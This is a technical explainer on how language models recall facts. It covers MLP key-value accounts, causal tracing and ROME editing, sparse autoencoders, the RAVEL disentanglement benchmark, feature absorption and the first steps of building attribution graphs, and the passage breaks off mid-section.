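# Sparse dictionaries and attribution graphs as evidence on how language models recall facts

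## The MLP account of factual recall and the idea of a sparse dictionary

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the text so far. Given "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a competent model puts most of its probability on "basketball", although the prompt doesn't name the sport. Training stored the fact somewhere in the model's weights, and some part of the computation has to retrieve it. Researchers call this retrieval "factual recall". They usually split a fact into a subject (Michael Jordan), a relation ("plays the sport of") and an attribute (basketball).

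Between 2020 and 2023, researchers developed a fairly specific account of factual recall that attributes it mainly to MLP layers. Much of the evidence came from experiments that switched off, restored or rewrote whole layers. Researchers have since developed a finer tool, the sparse dictionary, which breaks a model's internal activity into thousands or millions of units that people can often label. Using sparse dictionaries to check the MLP account requires a working knowledge of both.

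### How a prompt becomes an answer

The model first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Suppose that each word of the Jordan prompt is one token, which makes six. (Rarer names break into more pieces: "Pietro Mennea", an Italian sprinter, can take four.) Each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then updates the vector at every position. Each layer adds to what is already there:

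$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $x_i^{\ell}$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, and $a_i^{\ell}$ and $m_i^{\ell}$ are the contributions of that layer's attention and MLP parts. The running vector is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position, here the word "of", into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

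Attention is the only part of the model that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head assigns a weight to the current position and every earlier one, then copies in a weighted mix of the information there. Because heads have no access to later positions, the model cannot distinguish Michael Jordan from Michael Jackson at "Michael". The whole name is first available at "Jordan", which is the subject token.

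The MLP layer (short for multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. It compares the incoming vector with a large set of stored patterns and adds up an output for each pattern that matches:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Each term in the sum is one neuron. The function $f$ is typically a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so a neuron whose pattern $k_i$ does not match contributes nothing. MLP layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters, which makes them a natural place to look for stored facts.

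The layout does not determine where the model retrieves the sport. The model could add "basketball" at the position of "Jordan" and carry it to "of", or carry over only the person's identity and find the sport there. The attention heads could also add the sport as they move information between the two positions.

### The picture as it stood in 2023

The MLP-centred picture chose the first of these options. It amounts to four claims that experiments can test:

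1. MLP layers look up the subject's attributes at the subject token, in early and middle layers.
2. The lookup pairs a stored key, which matches the subject, with a stored value, which carries the attributes.
3. Attention then moves the attribute that the prompt asks for to the final position.
4. The fact sits in a narrow enough band of layers for an edit there to change it.

The first evidence for where the lookup happens came from causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) applied to GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They ran a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" normally and recorded every internal vector. They then ran it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, which lowered the probability of "Seattle". In a third run they kept the noise but restored one recorded vector, at one position and one layer,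 and measured how much of the lost probability returned. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single vector at the subject token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only the MLP contributions at that token recovered at most 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. *Circuit-Diff*, a paper from September 2026, reports a repeat of the procedure on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, with the widest gap between disabling MLP layers and disabling attention in layers 3 to 10.

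Causal tracing can show that a vector matters, but not what information it contains. To study that information, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, converted the vector at the subject token into a ranking of vocabulary words. For Joe Montana, the American football player, the top words in a middle-to-late layer of GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". They then measured what share of the top 50 words also occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share rose through the layers to almost half. Cancelling the MLP outputs in ten consecutive early layers of GPT-2 XL reduced the share by about 88%, while cancelling attention reduced it by less than 30%. The conversion to words is only approximate, especially in early layers, and a word that shares a Wikipedia passage with a subject is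 not always an attribute, but so large a gap is hard to explain by these flaws alone. The main disagreement with Meng and colleagues was about depth, since the cancelled layers were earlier than the middle layers that causal tracing had identified.

The idea of keys and values is older. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) interpreted each $k_i$ in the equation above as a key that detects a pattern in the text, and each $v_i$ as a value that makes certain next words more likely. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and asked graduate students to examine the 25 text fragments that triggered each key most strongly. The students found at least one recurring pattern for every key, and 3.6 on average. One key near the top of the model responded to passages about television shows. But a typical input activated hundreds of neurons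 in each layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top predicted word was not the top word for any single neuron in it.

That blending makes a coarser view attractive, and Meng and colleagues took one. They treated the whole pattern of neuron activity that a subject produces as the key, and the layer's whole output as the value. The parts of such a pattern need not mean anything on their own, whereas on the neuron-by-neuron reading a researcher should be able to identify the parts of a memory. Researchers use a sparse dictionary to look for units between the single neuron and the whole pattern.

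To study how information reaches the end of the prompt, Geva and colleagues (2023) blocked the final position from attending to the subject. In the middle and upper layers, this reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35% to 45%, and the effect came at earlier layers, which suggests that the relation reaches the final position before the subject's attributes do. In 68.2% of queries, the output of at least one attention layer at the final position had the answer as its top word, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. Just before this happened, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention seems to select an attribute from many candidates rather than just copy information.

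Two findings complicate this part of the account. In 30.2% of those attention events in GPT-2 XL, and 39.3% in GPT-J, a head's own weights linked the subject to the attribute, so some facts may be stored partly in attention heads. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) examines prompts of the same form, "plays the sport of", and describes several kinds of head whose outputs add up. Some attend to the subject and extract its attributes, whether or not they are relevant to the prompt. Others attend to the relation and promote many sports at once, and mixed heads do both. For Jordan, the attributes extracted from the subject and the sports promoted from the relation would both include basketball.

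The claim about editing rests on ROME, the method that Meng and colleagues built to test their account. ROME changes one weight matrix $W$ in one MLP layer so that the key for a subject, $k_*$, retrieves a new value: $\hat{W}k_* = v_*$. The update disturbs the layer's other stored pairs as little as possible. ROME could make GPT-2 XL place the Space Needle in Paris. On 7,500 deliberately false facts, the new answer became more probable than the old one in practically every case, and in 96.4% of cases when the prompt was reworded. For similar subjects, the model kept the correct answer 75.4% of the time, close to the 78.1% before editing. Edits generalised best when made at the subject token around layer 18, near the layers that tracing had identified. Meng and colleagues also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any given fact, so their claim is about a range of layers rather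 than a single one.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) raised the main doubt about this inference. Across 652 facts in GPT-J, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success. Adding the tracing result for each fact raised that only to 94.8%, so tracing does not predict the best layer to edit.

### Superposition

Many neurons respond to things with no visible connection, which makes them hard to use for studying the lookup more closely, even though they are the obvious units. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and a researcher would learn very little from seeing one fire on "Jordan". *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable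 as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) disputes this view of neurons.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons, as a direction in the space of activations. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number of directions that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks use these extra directions. They trained a network to store five concepts of varying importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were often present together, the network represented only the two most important. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, and at 90% it represented all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

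Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, use colours to illustrate why rarity helps. They represent three colours in two dimensions, with red as the direction $(1, 0)$, green as $(-\tfrac12, \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$ and blue as $(-\tfrac12, -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2})$. A dark red of strength one-third lands on the point $(\tfrac13, 0)$. A salmon colour made of full red with two-thirds each of green and blue lands on the same point, because $1 - \tfrac13 - \tfrac13 = \tfrac13$, so the two can't be distinguished from the point alone. If at most two of the three colours may be present at once, $(\tfrac13, 0)$ can only mean dark red. This restriction also excludes salmon and white, which need all three colours.

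Factual knowledge seems to suit this scheme, because a model has to represent far more people, places and sports than a layer has neurons, and any one token concerns only a few of them. The directions are not quite at right angles, so an active concept also registers weakly as others, and the network has to filter out or tolerate this interference.

Superposition may not fully explain unreadable neurons. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which it could not occur and still found polysemantic neurons. In their simplest case, one on-off neuron serves four equally common, mutually exclusive concepts, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one concept, the prediction loss is about 0.8. If it fires for two, the loss is about 0.7, so training favours the second, less readable arrangement.

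### The sparse autoencoder

If an activation is a sum of a few directions drawn from a large set, one can try to learn the set. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does this with a small network of its own, which researchers train on activations collected from the language model. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a list of numbers $f_i$, one for each feature in the dictionary. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction $d_i$ by its number and adds the results, which gives the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The terms $b_d$ and $b_e$ are learned constants. Training minimises

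$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where the squared error rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second term, the L1 penalty, charges for every bit of feature activity. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active and usually a worse reconstruction. Other designs drop the penalty and simply keep the $K$ largest features.

Suppose a toy dictionary has four features in a three-dimensional space, with invented labels: "basketball" with direction $(1, 0, 0)$, "Chicago" with $(0, 1, 0)$, "music" with $(0, 0, 1)$ and "chemistry" with $(-0.6, -0.8, 0)$. The encoder measures the activation along each direction and subtracts 0.2, and $b_d$ is zero. The activation at "Jordan" is $x = (2.2, 1.2, 0.1)$.

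- "Basketball" gets $2.2 - 0.2 = 2.0$ and "Chicago" gets $1.2 - 0.2 = 1.0$.
- "Music" gets $0.1 - 0.2 = -0.1$ and "chemistry" gets $-2.28 - 0.2 = -2.48$, both of which the ReLU sets to zero.
- The reconstruction is $2.0\,(1,0,0) + 1.0\,(0,1,0) = (2.0, 1.0, 0)$, which leaves an error of $(0.2, 0.2, 0.1)$.

With $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is $0.09$ for the error plus $0.30$ for the penalty, or $0.39$. The dictionary now describes an unreadable vector as "basketball and Chicago, plus a remainder". In a real dictionary, the remainder can contain information the model uses.

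The loss does not refer to meaning, so people or another language model label each feature afterwards by reading texts on which it fires. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer model with 512 MLP neurons, and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) developed the same approach in parallel in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) extended it to Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. A related network, the transcoder, predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. *Circuit Tracing* uses transcoders to replace the MLP layers with readable features, and represents whatever the features miss as error nodes.

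Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review an evaluation on 113 yes-or-no tasks, including deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used SAE features of Gemma-2-9B did no better than those that used the raw activations. Peng and colleagues conclude that SAEs are more useful for discovering concepts that nobody specified in advance. Studying factual recall requires both testing for known concepts and discovering others, because a classifier on raw activations can check whether "basketball" is present at "Jordan" but will not reveal what else the MLP layers wrote there.

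### Ablation and steering

A feature that fires on "Jordan" may play no part in the answer. Researchers test this by changing the feature and observing the model's output. One such change is ablation, which sets the feature's activation to zero. In the toy example, ablating the "basketball" feature means subtracting $2.0\,(1,0,0)$ from the original activation vector, which leaves $(0.2, 1.2, 0.1)$. If the probability of the answer "basketball" then falls, the feature contributed to it. This method preserves the reconstruction error. Ablating the feature in the reconstruction and inserting the result into the model would instead give $(0, 1.0, 0)$, and any change in the answer could equally come from losing the reconstruction error.

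Steering raises, lowers or reverses a feature. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) prompted Claude 3.5 Haiku, another Anthropic model, for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California that they had found on a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

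Results of this kind are persuasive but can mislead. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, discuss errors in both directions. An intervention can change the answer by activating a route the model does not normally use. Conversely, a model that normally uses two routes to the same answer may still give that answer when one of them is ablated.

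### Feature splitting and feature absorption

The features depend on the dictionary. In feature splitting, a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. For example, "math" may become "algebra" and "geometry". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) reports separate features for tokens that begin with a capital L and tokens that begin with a lowercase l. A "basketball" feature could split into players, teams and rules. Splitting does little harm if the researcher finds all the pieces, but ablating only one would understate the concept's role.

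Absorption is harder to spot. Chanin and colleagues studied a feature in a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B that appeared to fire consistently on tokens beginning with S but did not fire on "short". A different feature, specific to the word "short", fired instead. Its direction contained a small component of "begins with S", and ablating it damaged the model's ability to name the first letter. When they removed that component before ablating, the ablation no longer had this effect. They found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and varying the dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

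The loss causes this, as the toy example shows. If the dictionary also had a "Michael Jordan" feature pointing along $(2, 1, 0)$, that feature alone, with an activation of about 2.24, would give the same reconstruction as "basketball" at 2.0 and "Chicago" at 1.0. The penalty would drop from 0.30 to about 0.22. Training would thus favour a dictionary in which "basketball" fires for most players but not for Jordan. The examples that Chanin and colleagues measured concern spelling, but the same pressure exists wherever one concept implies another. A missing attribute feature at the subject token is therefore weak evidence that the attribute is missing.

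### What would confirm, refine or overturn the four claims

Lamsiyah and colleagues propose a scale for evidence that a feature plays a part in a mechanism. Evidence is weak if features merely fire together, moderate if a targeted intervention has the predicted effect, and strong if the study also controls for reconstruction error and tests other routes to the answer. The outcomes below assume at least a targeted intervention. A successful edit on its own is little evidence for or against the claim about editing, since edits work at many layers. The useful evidence is how an edit affects the features that carried the old fact.

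| Claim | Would confirm it | Would refine it | Would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP layers look up attributes at the subject token | Early and middle MLP layers write "basketball" at "Jordan", and removing it there lowers the answer's probability | These layers write the sport for some subjects only, or write a broader category that later layers narrow down | The sport first appears at the final position or in the attention heads, and removing every trace of it at "Jordan" changes nothing |
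| The lookup pairs a key with a value | Features that match the name write the attribute directly | Many partial matches add up to the attribute, or one lookup feeds another | No identifiable set of features links the name to the attribute, even after allowing for absorption and error |
| Attention moves the attribute to the final position | Attention carries the sport from "Jordan" to "of", and blocking that route removes the answer | Attention also brings the identity of the person, or the relation adds its own support for the answer | The model finds the sport at "of" from the person's identity alone |
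| The fact sits in a band where an edit can change it | An edit inside the band replaces the features that carried the old fact, and edits elsewhere do not | The edit adds a stronger signal and leaves the old features active | Edits far outside the band replace the same features equally well |

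## Cities and their countries: what features are active on a subject's name

An SAE turns the vector at a subject token into a short list of active features, typically between 20 and 200 according to *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager et al., 2025). For "Paris", the list could mix three kinds of feature. An identity feature represents the subject itself and fires on mentions of Paris and little else. A category feature fires on cities, or on capitals, in any country. An attribute feature represents something true of the subject, so a "France" feature should fire on Paris, Lyon and Marseille.

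The MLP-centred picture predicts attribute features at "Paris" by the middle layers, not just identity and category features.

Features labelled "Paris", "capital" and "France" could all fire on the same word, so a label is a poor guide to the kind of feature. A better test is to replace a feature's value on Paris with its value on Tokyo and then ask the model about Paris. Replacing a feature that identifies the city should change every fact the model gives. Replacing a "capital" feature should change nothing, because both cities are capitals. Replacing the country features should change the model's answer for the country to Japan but leave its answer for the language as French.

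### The RAVEL benchmark

*RAVEL*, by Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), introduces a benchmark for replacements of this sort. Its subjects are cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each of the 3,552 cities has a country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. For their experiments on Llama2-7B, a 32-layer model from Meta, Huang and colleagues kept the 800 cities and 90 prompt templates that the model handled best. It answered 97.1% of these prompts correctly, so a wrong answer after an intervention is rarely one the model would have given anyway.

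Each test uses two prompts. The base prompt is an unfinished statement of a fact, such as "Paris is in the continent of". The source prompt mentions another city and can be as simple as "Tokyo is a large city". The researcher runs the source prompt, records the values of the chosen features at the last token of "Tokyo", and writes them over the values of the same features at the last token of "Paris" while the model processes the base prompt. Since a source prompt like this does not call for a country, any information about Japan that transfers is something the model had already added when it processed the name.

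Suppose $F_A$ is the set of features that a method has picked out for attribute $A$, and $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer after the swap. The benchmark computes two scores:

$$\mathrm{Cause}(A) = \Pr\big[\hat{y} = A_{\text{source}}\big], \qquad \mathrm{Iso}(A) = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{B \neq A} \Pr\big[\hat{y} = B_{\text{base}}\big]$$

The cause score is the share of prompts about $A$ on which the answer changes to the source city's value. The isolation score is the share of prompts about the other $n-1$ attributes on which the answer stays the same. The disentanglement score is the average of the two.

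### One swap by hand

Suppose a toy dictionary describes Paris as "France" 3, "Europe" 2, "French" 2 and "capital" 1, and Tokyo as "Japan" 3, "Asia" 2, "Japanese" 2 and "capital" 1. Suppose also that the later layers score possible answers in a simple way:

- A country's score is the activation of its own feature.
- A continent's score is its own feature plus half the activation of any country in it.
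- A language's score is its own feature plus the full activation of the country where people speak it.

The researcher takes "France" and "Japan" as the country features and copies their values from Tokyo to Paris. Paris now has "France" at 0 and "Japan" at 3, and its other features are unchanged.

| Prompt about Paris | Scores before | Scores after | Answer wanted | Answer given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
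| Country | France 3, Japan 0 | France 0, Japan 3 | Japan | Japan |
| Continent | Europe 3.5, Asia 0 | Europe 2, Asia 1.5 | Europe | Europe |
| Language | French 5, Japanese 0 | French 2, Japanese 3 | French | Japanese |

The cause score is 1. The isolation score is ½ because the continent stayed the same but the language changed. The disentanglement score is 0.75.

Copying Tokyo's entire vector changes every answer, which gives a cause score of 1 and an isolation score of 0. Copying nothing gives a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1. Both interventions are useless but average 0.5, so a method that scores 0.5 may not have separated anything.

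In the toy example, the dictionary was perfect, and the failure on language arose because the invented model infers the language partly from the country. A low isolation score can therefore mean either that the features are mixed up or that the model derives one fact from another in later layers. The desired outcome is also odd, since the training data never included a city in Japan but not in Asia.

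### How the SAE compared

Huang and colleagues trained a 16,384-feature SAE for each type of subject on vectors from 100,000 Wikipedia sentences. To find the features for the country, they trained a linear classifier to predict a city's country from its feature activations. An L1 penalty pushed most of the classifier's weights to zero, and they kept the features whose weights exceeded a threshold. This procedure selects features that predict the country, whether or not they affect the model's answer.

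They compared the SAE with six other methods. PCA, like the SAE, learns its features without labels. It uses the directions in which the vectors vary most. The other five methods are supervised. RLAP is a probe that looks for directions from which a classifier can predict the attribute. DBM learns which raw coordinates of the residual stream to swap, while DAS learns new directions to swap along. Both train on examples of the answers that a successful swap should produce. Their multi-task versions, MDBM and MDAS, are also trained to leave the other attributes unchanged. All figures below are percentages for names that the methods had not seen in training.

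| Method | Disentanglement, all subjects | Cause, a city's country | Isolation, a city's country |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 39.5 | 58.6 | 36.3 |
| SAE | 48.6 | 70.0 | 40.4 |
| RLAP | 48.8 | 55.8 | 38.2 |
| DBM | 52.2 | 70.6 | 44.8 |
| MDBM | 53.7 | 73.0 | 58.6 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 83.8 | 30.1 |
| MDAS | 60.1 | 65.6 | 82.7 |

On average, the SAE did about as well as leaving the model alone, and it failed in two different ways. The features selected for a city's language changed the language only 5.0% of the time and preserved the other attributes 91.8% of the time, so they had little effect. The features selected for the country usually changed the country, but on more than half of the other prompts the model no longer gave the right answer for the original city. This result is consistent with a set that mixes attribute features with identity features, and raw coordinates gave nearly the same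 result.

MDAS shows that much of this was avoidable. It found directions that changed the country nearly as often as the SAE's features did and preserved the other attributes twice as often, so the model represents the country at least partly separately from the others. However, MDAS trains directly on the benchmark's objective, so it is better treated as an estimate of what is possible than as a competing method. The SAE was also small and was trained on little data by the standards of later dictionaries.

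Even MDAS could not fully separate country from language, or latitude from longitude. All five supervised methods had difficulty separating these pairs, which suggests that the model itself links the two attributes in each pair, as in the toy example.

### Identity first, then country

The benchmark also contains evidence on whether the vector at the subject token represents the subject's attributes or only its identity. Huang and colleagues trained linear probes on this vector at layer 7. The probes predicted every attribute of a city or laureate, even a laureate's birth year, with 100% accuracy when names from the training set appeared in new sentences. For new names, accuracy was 96% for a city's continent, 78% for its country, 60% for its language, 18% for its latitude, and 1% for a laureate's birth year.

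A probe can learn the answer for each name it was trained on, so it can succeed on those names even if the vector represents only the subject's identity. It can succeed on new cities only if the vectors for cities in the same country have something in common. By this standard, layer 7 contains a representation of country that is shared between cities, but hardly any shared representation of birth year.

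Directions that MDAS learned in the earliest layers did not work on new cities. Those learned from about layer 8 onward changed the country fairly reliably, and the isolation score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, where disentanglement was highest. These results agree with the first claim of the MLP-centred picture, about where and roughly when attributes appear. They do not show that MLP layers add the attributes, because the swaps act on the residual stream, to which attention also contributes.

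### Public SAEs on GPT-2 small

Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, tried the test on four SAEs that other researchers had released. GPT-2 small is a weak model, so they gave it five worked examples in each prompt and used only 40 cities, all with single-token names. They also replaced the classifier with a mask over the features, which they trained on swaps so that it selected features by their effect.

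An SAE from OpenAI scored best of the four. With the country as the target, it scored 73% at layer 1 and 70% at layer 5, while a mask over raw coordinates scored 71% and 73%. The other three scored between 43% and 64%. DAS reached 94% at both layers.

The figure of about 70% for raw coordinates overstates how well they separate country from continent. To change the country, the mask swapped 89% of the coordinates, which changed the country 96% of the time but preserved the continent only 46% of the time. To change the continent, it swapped 12%, which preserved the country 97% of the time, but the continent matched the target only 48% of the time. Swapping every coordinate in the first case and none in the second would give roughly the same results, if a little under half of the city pairs share a continent. The OpenAI SAE shows nearly the same pattern, so it too probably separated very little.

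The DAS figure also needs some caution. Chaudhary and Geiger split pairs of cities between training and testing, so the same 40 cities appear in both. DAS could have learned what to do with each city's identity, as the probes did with familiar laureates. Its score fell after layer 7, which Chaudhary and Geiger attribute to the model moving information about the city away from the city's token, as the MLP-centred picture predicts.

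Reconstruction error also reduced the model's knowledge of the cities. Passing a city's vector through the OpenAI SAE at layer 1, without any swap, preserved 95% of that knowledge. One of two SAEs from Apollo, a research organisation, preserved 1% or less.

### Larger models and newer dictionaries

The RAVEL task in *SAEBench* covers cities and Nobel laureates and uses Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model. Karvonen and colleagues train a mask on 7,000 examples and test it on 3,000 others. A supervised method that combines a mask with MDAS scores 0.87.

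Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran this task five times on a widely used public SAE with about 65,000 features. The average disentanglement score was 0.706, from a cause score of 0.676 and an isolation score of 0.736. A dictionary a quarter of the size scored 0.696. The score varied by only about 0.001 between runs on the larger SAE, so it is at least repeatable. These SAEs do separate attributes to some extent, unlike the one in the original RAVEL study. The model, the dictionary, the attributes and the method of selecting features all changed between the two studies, so the scores alone do not show which change helped.

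One finding from *SAEBench* indicates what limits the score. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together in a nested dictionary, did best on RAVEL. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the nesting protects broad features from splitting and absorption. In their example of absorption, the "Asia" feature does not fire on India, so for Delhi the "India" feature would encode both the country and the continent.

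Karvonen and colleagues also found that RAVEL scores were best with more than 400 features active at once. They suspect that very sparse dictionaries combine several concepts into one feature. If so, the dictionaries that best separate the facts about Paris also describe it with the longest and least readable lists of features.

Absorption is probably not the whole explanation. *C²R* (2026) describes a training constraint that reduces both splitting and absorption, yet leaves the RAVEL score about level with that of an ordinary SAE. A learned mask may already compensate for splitting by selecting all the pieces. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) reports that SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions score notably lower on RAVEL than ordinary ones, although the model predicts text about equally well with either inserted. Both Apollo SAEs were trained with a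 version of this method.

### Which cities get a feature of their own

A city is more likely to have its own identity feature if it appears often in the SAE's training data, and larger dictionaries have features for rarer cities. Templeton and colleagues found this pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet for cities, chemical elements, animals and foods, using dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features.

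They also found a frequency threshold above which a concept is more likely than not to have a feature. The threshold is slightly less than one divided by the number of live features, meaning those that ever fire. The largest dictionary had about 12 million live features, so its threshold was a little under one occurrence in 12 million tokens. By this rule of thumb, a dictionary would need around a billion live features to be likely to have one for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens.

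Models can recall facts about many things rarer than that threshold. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary. A missing feature for a borough is therefore not evidence that the model fails to recognise its name. Recognition has its own, separate features.

An experiment on artificial data suggests that SAE training itself causes the bias towards common concepts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created 100-dimensional vectors from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time. The most common features were active in about one vector in 16, and the rarest in about one in 300,000. Four SAE designs, each with room for exactly 3,200 features, explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the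 true features, almost all from the most common, and the fourth recovered 43%. The artificial features were independent of each other, unlike real facts about cities, so the percentages may not apply to language models.

A dictionary would therefore have to represent a small town with broader features, such as "town" or "France", plus a remainder that it fails to reconstruct. For Paris, the risk is absorption, since a "Paris" feature could also encode France, Europe and French, leaving no separate country feature to swap. RAVEL cannot show this difference because it averages over cities, and it probably favours famous ones because it selects the cities that the model knows best.

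### From "fires on Paris" to "carries the fact"

A feature may fire on "Paris" and have passages about France as its strongest examples without carrying the fact that Paris is in France. The inference can fail at several points.

A feature's label may be wrong for most of its activity. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the Golden Gate Bridge feature, the best-known feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, fires most strongly on text about the bridge, but most of the text it fires on is not about the bridge. A "France" feature that fires weakly on "Paris" may likewise be responding to something other than France.

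The firing may also be a side effect of superposition. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) gives the arithmetic. If the vector is a sum of features with strengths $z_j$ and unit directions $d_j$, then measuring it along direction $d_i$ gives

$$d_i \cdot x = z_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (d_i \cdot d_j)\, z_j$$

The sum is interference from other active features. If the "France" and "wine" features overlap by 0.3, a passage about Californian wine where "wine" is active at 3 gives "France" a reading of 0.9, although France is absent. The threshold in an SAE's encoder removes small readings but can let larger ones through.

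A feature can fire on exactly the right cities without writing anything about France into the residual stream. Chanin tested how well standard measures detect this. He kept an SAE's encoder, so that each feature fired on the same tokens as before, but shuffled the directions they write among the features. Classifiers that used the features were about as accurate as before, at 0.857 against 0.858, and the accuracy of automatic labels stayed at 0.790. The RAVEL score fell from 0.697 to 0.290. Some of that fall is probably due to general damage to the vector, because *SAEBench* inserts the SAE's reconstruction without adding back the error, and a shuffled dictionary reconstructs the vector badly. The classifier and label scores are more informative, because they show that neither a good label nor an accurate classifier is evidence about what a feature writes.

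A successful swap is better evidence, though it too has a limit. Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with versions that they had partly fixed at random values:

| Type of SAE | RAVEL score |
|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.72–0.74 |
| Directions fixed at random values | 0.57–0.62 |
| Encoder fixed at random values | 0.63 |
| Directions kept close to random starting values | 0.73, and up to 0.78 with more active features |

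"Close" here allows each direction to turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves room for learning. Fully random directions lost at least 0.1, so training contributes something. But the mask can include any of 73,728 features, and some combination of that many directions may change the country even if no single feature means "France". A successful swap therefore shows that the vector at "Paris" contains the country and that later layers use it. It is much weaker evidence that any one feature is the unit in which the model stores the fact.

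A swap also does not show that the chosen features are the only route to the answer. Karvonen and colleagues note that steering a few features can change a model's behaviour even when many others represent the same concept. They regard ablation as the stronger test, because it removes the concept's influence only if the researcher has found all the features that represent it.

### Discovery rather than control

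One reply to results like these is Peng and colleagues' view that SAEs are better suited to discovery than to work on known concepts. They expect a reconstruction to contain less information than the original vector, so a classifier trained on the original has an advantage.

RAVEL is the kind of task on which they expect SAEs to lose to supervised methods. MDAS needs someone to choose "country" as the attribute of interest and supply thousands of labelled swaps before it can find anything. On this argument, the gap between 0.71 and 0.87 is a reason to use supervised methods for known attributes, but not to stop using SAEs to look for unknown ones.

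The results from random dictionaries are harder to answer this way, because those dictionaries were also readable. Korznikov and colleagues found that automatic labels predicted when a feature would fire with 88% accuracy for an SAE kept close to random directions and 90% for a fully trained one. A list of readable features on "Paris" is therefore a list of hypotheses about what the model represents there. Testing one means changing the feature's contribution to the original vector, leaving the reconstruction error in place, and checking both the answer that should change and the answers that should not.

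## How an attribution graph is built and read

The swaps on city names show that a vector contains a country and that later layers use it, but not how the country got there. An SAE can't show this either, because it describes the model's activity at one point, not the computation between that point and the next. Suppose one SAE finds a "Lyon" feature in the vector entering an MLP layer, and another finds a "France" feature in the vector leaving it. If the MLP-centred picture is right, the layer used the first to produce the second. But this is hard to trace, because the layer has thousands of neurons and each SAE feature is typically a mixture of very many neurons.

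An attribution graph traces such steps from the prompt to the answer. Building one requires transcoders in place of SAEs.

### Bridging the MLP's nonlinearity

Besides the number of neurons, another difficulty is that the connection from "Lyon" to "France" depends on what else is active, so a measurement on one prompt may not hold on the next. For example, a neuron between them might compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 3)$, where $a$ is the strength of "Lyon" and $b$ the strength of some other feature. If $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 0, the neuron outputs 0, and a small change in $a$ has no effect. If $a$ is 2 and $b$ is 2, a small change in $a$ changes the output by the same amount.

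*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses a feature for Polish surnames to illustrate the limits of an experiment on one input. The experiment might show that this feature activates some later feature, but not whether English surnames activate the later feature too, or whether the Polish surname feature sometimes fires without activating it.

Their solution is to train a transcoder to do the MLP layer's job:

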